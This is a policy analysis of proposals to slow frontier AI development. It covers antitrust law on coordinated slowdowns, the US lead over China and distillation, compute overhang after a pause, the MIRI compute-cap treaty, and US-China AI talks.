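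On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures restricts how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors might give companies more confidence in one another, but a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

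### May competitors agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

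A court might reject safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic, but companies would have to gamble on that. If they lost in court, they could owe three times the damages they caused.

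The legal risk depends on the design. A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so it runs little risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor who triggers the pauses are easier to defend than a direct pact between rivals. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, but Felstead points out that they would also prove in court that an agreement exists. They are therefore the measures most likely to get companies sued.

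Other lawyers think antitrust law leaves more room for such agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created trouble for themselves by the way they spoke about their plans. According to Clubic, he would have preferred them to emphasise joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

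A shared standard can also break competition law if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could face a similar complaint if they agreed on a 14-day wait and also agreed that nobody would wait longer.

On 18 September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that this makes paid subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. The case will depend largely on whether public endorsements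 amount to an agreement. A court could easily find that they don't, but the companies would lose that defence if they signed a pact.

Regulators have not settled the question. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for views on replacements in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. By October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

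Officials have given informal answers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share information about cyber threats, but that statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development.

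The companies disagree about what government support they need to coordinate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted government support, including a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman and Lehane said OpenAI could start without a waiver. Both could be right if OpenAI means exchanging safety research and Amodei means agreeing on a speed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked for a broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

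Few outside experts support an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. Any group of developers that wanted to slow down together could ask for one now.

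### Would limits protect the companies that proposed them?

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that keep smaller rivals out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules, quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply.

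Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. In a post reproduced by The Code, he points out that SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic has advocated stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. This largely answers the complaint about paperwork, but not Gomez's objection to who writes the rules, which applies whatever they cost.

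Thresholds also stop protecting a challenger once it gets close to the frontier. Suppose every covered company may take one fourfold step in effective compute every six months, and a newcomer is 16 times behind the leader. The newcomer needs two steps, or a year, to reach the leader's current level, but by then the leader has also taken two steps and is still 16 times ahead. Regulators could avoid keeping the ranking fixed by letting any company with equivalent safeguards build up to the level that evaluators have already approved for another.

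The objection about incumbents is strongest against a private agreement, because the companies in it would choose the terms and could exclude others. Karpf makes a version of this point when he asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. A legislature can at least hear from smaller companies, though large ones lobby it too.

If officials make the decision, an administration could also use a power to halt training against a company that criticised it, or decline to use it against a friendly one. It wouldn't need a new law to do this, since the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June without one. Legislation could make such abuse less likely by setting criteria, requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. But if the criteria were as strict as those in Anthropic's October draft, officials could rarely act.

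### Where legislation stands

A law could impose penalties, cover companies that refuse to cooperate and remove most of the antitrust risk. In June, Felstead thought such a law was the cleanest solution but saw no sign of one coming soon.

The president is an obstacle. Trump answered Amodei's September essay by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He later signed the accord, which shows that he accepts some voluntary oversight, but a legal limit on pace would go much further.

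Members of Congress were working on several narrower measures in mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable:

- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had folded it into the annual defence bill.
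- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a federal framework for AI under discussion, which OpenAI supported.
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards for advanced models and give the government a role in testing.

As they were described at the time, none of the three would cap the step between models or require a wait. The Banks–Schiff exemption would protect companies that warn each other about a dangerous model, but apparently not companies that agree to stop building one. Amodei's November outline would require a wait, but it isn't a bill.

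## Would a limit hand the lead to China or store up a sudden jump?

An American law could leave Chinese developers free to continue, so opponents of slowing down say it would give China the lead. They also warn of overhang, in which chips and methods accumulate during a pause and let developers advance suddenly when it ends. Current estimates suggest that a moderate American slowdown would shrink the US lead, while a long, complete stop would probably lose it. Capping the first step after a pause would prevent the largest jumps.

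### The case that any slowdown forfeits the lead

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him but argues the opposite. By his reasoning, a one-year American pause would leave the United States five months behind if its lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep up their pace. Recursive self-improvement would raise the stakes, because whoever automated AI research first might turn a small lead into a large one.

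Amodei accepts part of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". In Amodei's view, the size of the lead limits how much the United States can slow down without falling behind.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's average of about seven months. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports three to six, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* finds that Chinese equivalents of new American models appear roughly four to six months later. Trump put the lead at a year or more and said some people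 put it at two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Part of the disagreement over China's lag comes from when the count starts. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. Jie Tang, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If it does so in December, for example, the lag will be about six months counted from Anthropic's public release of a Mythos-class model, but ten counted from February, when the company already had Mythos.

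### How much China gains by following

Whether China would slow down too depends on how much of its progress comes from following American developers. The ChinaTalk article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, but followers can also buy training data for a fraction of what the leaders paid months earlier, copy methods that others have proven, or steal secrets.

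The estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP starts from the finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute, it concludes that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap. The ChinaTalk author suspects that drafting as a whole closes somewhat more.

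The length of the lead from a compute advantage depends on the pace of progress. A 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, roughly its recent rate. If growth sped up to 36-fold a year in both countries, the same advantage would give a lead of only about nine months.

The distillation figure is less certain, because IFP had little evidence to calibrate it. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But it is much easier for a developer to copy its own larger model than to match a rival's best one. Like IFP, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

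Chinese developers copy US models on a large scale. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice has spread from research into industry, though it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying would make it hard to overtake them.

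### What a slowdown would do to the gap

If American companies waited six more months to release each new model, Chinese developers would go about six months without new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the lead and perhaps widen it. Release delays are the easier case because they don't slow American capabilities.

Limits on inputs, such as compute for research, would shorten the American lead, but the ChinaTalk author thinks they probably wouldn't end it. Each further advance takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute would reduce the lead by less than it might seem. On IFP's figures, each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months, so developers that gave up half would see their underlying lead fall from 13 months to just under ten. If Chinese companies still recovered half of that by drafting,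 the visible gap would be about five months.

A severe limit, such as the AI Futures Project's suggested 5 per cent cap on research compute, would shorten the lead much more. If a company now spends half its compute on research to improve its models, the cap would cut that research compute tenfold and remove nearly 11 months of the 13-month lead.

A complete stop would be worse, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on the market. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It would then have no leader to learn from and far less compute than the Americans, so it might pull ahead only slowly.

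Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have so far cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If these defences last, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also slow China less. They may not last, because resellers offer Chinese users access through foreign proxies. Developers who connect their own software to Claude can also still see its actions, such as file edits and test runs, even when Anthropic hides the model's reasoning.

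ChinaTalk's conclusion seems reasonable for a slowdown that delays progress by a few months, and it weakens the claim that every month of delay is a month lost to China. It gives little support for the United States alone taking the extra year or two that Amodei has spoken of.

A wider lead might not make Washington more willing to slow down. Qian asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China drives the debate more than benchmarks do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's AI goals.

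### Would progress leap ahead after a freeze?

Nora Belrose's 2023 case against pausing AI includes the overhang argument. Scott Alexander, in a summary reproduced on a wiki page titled *Nora Belrose*, describes her concern as a "compute overhang" that leads to a takeoff too fast for researchers to study. Some opponents of a pause add that governments would foresee the jump and keep extending the pause to avoid it.

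Suppose a rule freezes the size of training runs for a year, while a developer's stock of chips grows fourfold and its methods become three times as efficient. If its best model starts with an effective compute of 1, the developer can reach 3 by the end of the year by training a new model of the old size with the better methods. Once the freeze ends, a run on all its chips reaches 12, a fourfold step.

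If the rule bans new frontier runs, the best model's effective compute is still at 1 when the ban ends, and the first run after that is a twelvefold step. The table also includes a cap limiting each model to twice the effective compute of the last, with three months between steps.

| Rule during the year | Best model at the end | First run with no cap | First run with the cap | Extra time to reach 12 under the cap |
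|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen run size | 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 months |
| No new frontier runs | 1 | 12 | 2 | 9 months |

Without a freeze, the developer would also have reached 12 after a year, in four steps of about 1.9 each. Resuming without a cap therefore wipes out the whole delay and replaces four moderate steps with one large one. The cap keeps some of the delay and gives evaluators models to test along the way. Supporters of a pause could also reply that the year would be useful if researchers used it to improve safety.

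The example assumes that chips and methods accumulate at full speed. A company that expected a long freeze would probably buy fewer chips, or use more of them to serve customers. It might also find fewer new methods without large runs to test them on, though the 2025 study of past innovations found that most compute ceilings would have made little difference. Post-training would continue unless the rule covered it.

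Nobody has frozen frontier training for a year, so there is no direct evidence of how large a jump would follow. OpenAI's perplexity graph shows a loosely similar pattern, with pretraining barely improving from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then improving quickly. But OpenAI was under no restriction, and the flat stretch may partly reflect how perplexity was measured. Chinese developers have kept improving with far less compute than their American rivals, so a shortage of chips doesn't stop progress. Part of their progress came from following the leaders, though, and a worldwide freeze would give Chinese developers fewer new models to follow.

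### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario meant to deal with both foreign rivals and sudden jumps. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the project as wanting a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

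The AI 2040 plan answers the objection that a limit would hand the lead to China by binding both China and the United States. It reduces overhang because development continues at a controlled pace, so less progress piles up than under a freeze. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan would also make AI research transparent, let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, and stop any state from suddenly turning a large cluster of chips into a superintelligence project. Enforcement depends on the most dangerous progress needing big data centres and scarce chips, and would be much harder if better methods made small clusters dangerous.

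Economic growth would continue under Plan A, and Rodriguez and Cox describe it as "roughly doubling every year" in the scenario. Critics object instead to the plan's premise. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

To get a deal, Lifland would first pause American AI research, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would switch to Plan B. It would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. The opening pause is risky because it uses up part of a short lead before China has promised anything. On the estimates above, the United States would probably still be ahead after a pause of two or three months.

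### A treaty with compute ceilings

Lifland's other acceptable deal, which he calls Plan S, is the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. It would stop progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

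The MIRI draft sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.
- Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The limit on chips makes secret training slow. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

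Better methods would weaken these limits every year, so the treaty also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips after two years and below one after three to give the same protection. Regulators would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. A single breakthrough could also make the limits too loose with little warning. The transformer cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress.

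To deal with rivals, the treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a council that other countries could join. The two would use export controls and sanctions to press the others to comply, and could go further to disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. The drafters think a deal between the two alone would not last, because the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

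The risk of a sudden jump could return when the treaty ended. The drafters would lift it only after conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems were met, but those conditions don't limit the size of the first step afterwards. The research restrictions would keep methods from building up, though chips could still accumulate in monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

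### Talks and export controls

Amodei would hold talks with China while keeping the American lead "as large as possible" through measures including export controls on chips. He wants this lead to give democracies room to slow down. Lifland notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay. He thinks a domestic slowdown can't last long enough to make the risk very small.

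Chip controls and talks about AI risk can work against each other. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Beijing is also suspicious of the case for pacing. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

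The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says they set no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents it covers or what each side must share. Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

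In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he announced one concrete result after the Shenzhen meeting, an agreement between the leaders that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

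The two governments have not announced any limit on the size of training runs, the step between models or the time between them. Shared testing methods could still be useful later, since countries that wanted to enforce a capability limit would have to agree on how to test for it. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the same summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

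The incident channel could matter most after a serious accident, but that is also when a government has the most reason to stay silent. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, Trivium expects that it would go quiet after a major AI incident before sharing what had happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda.
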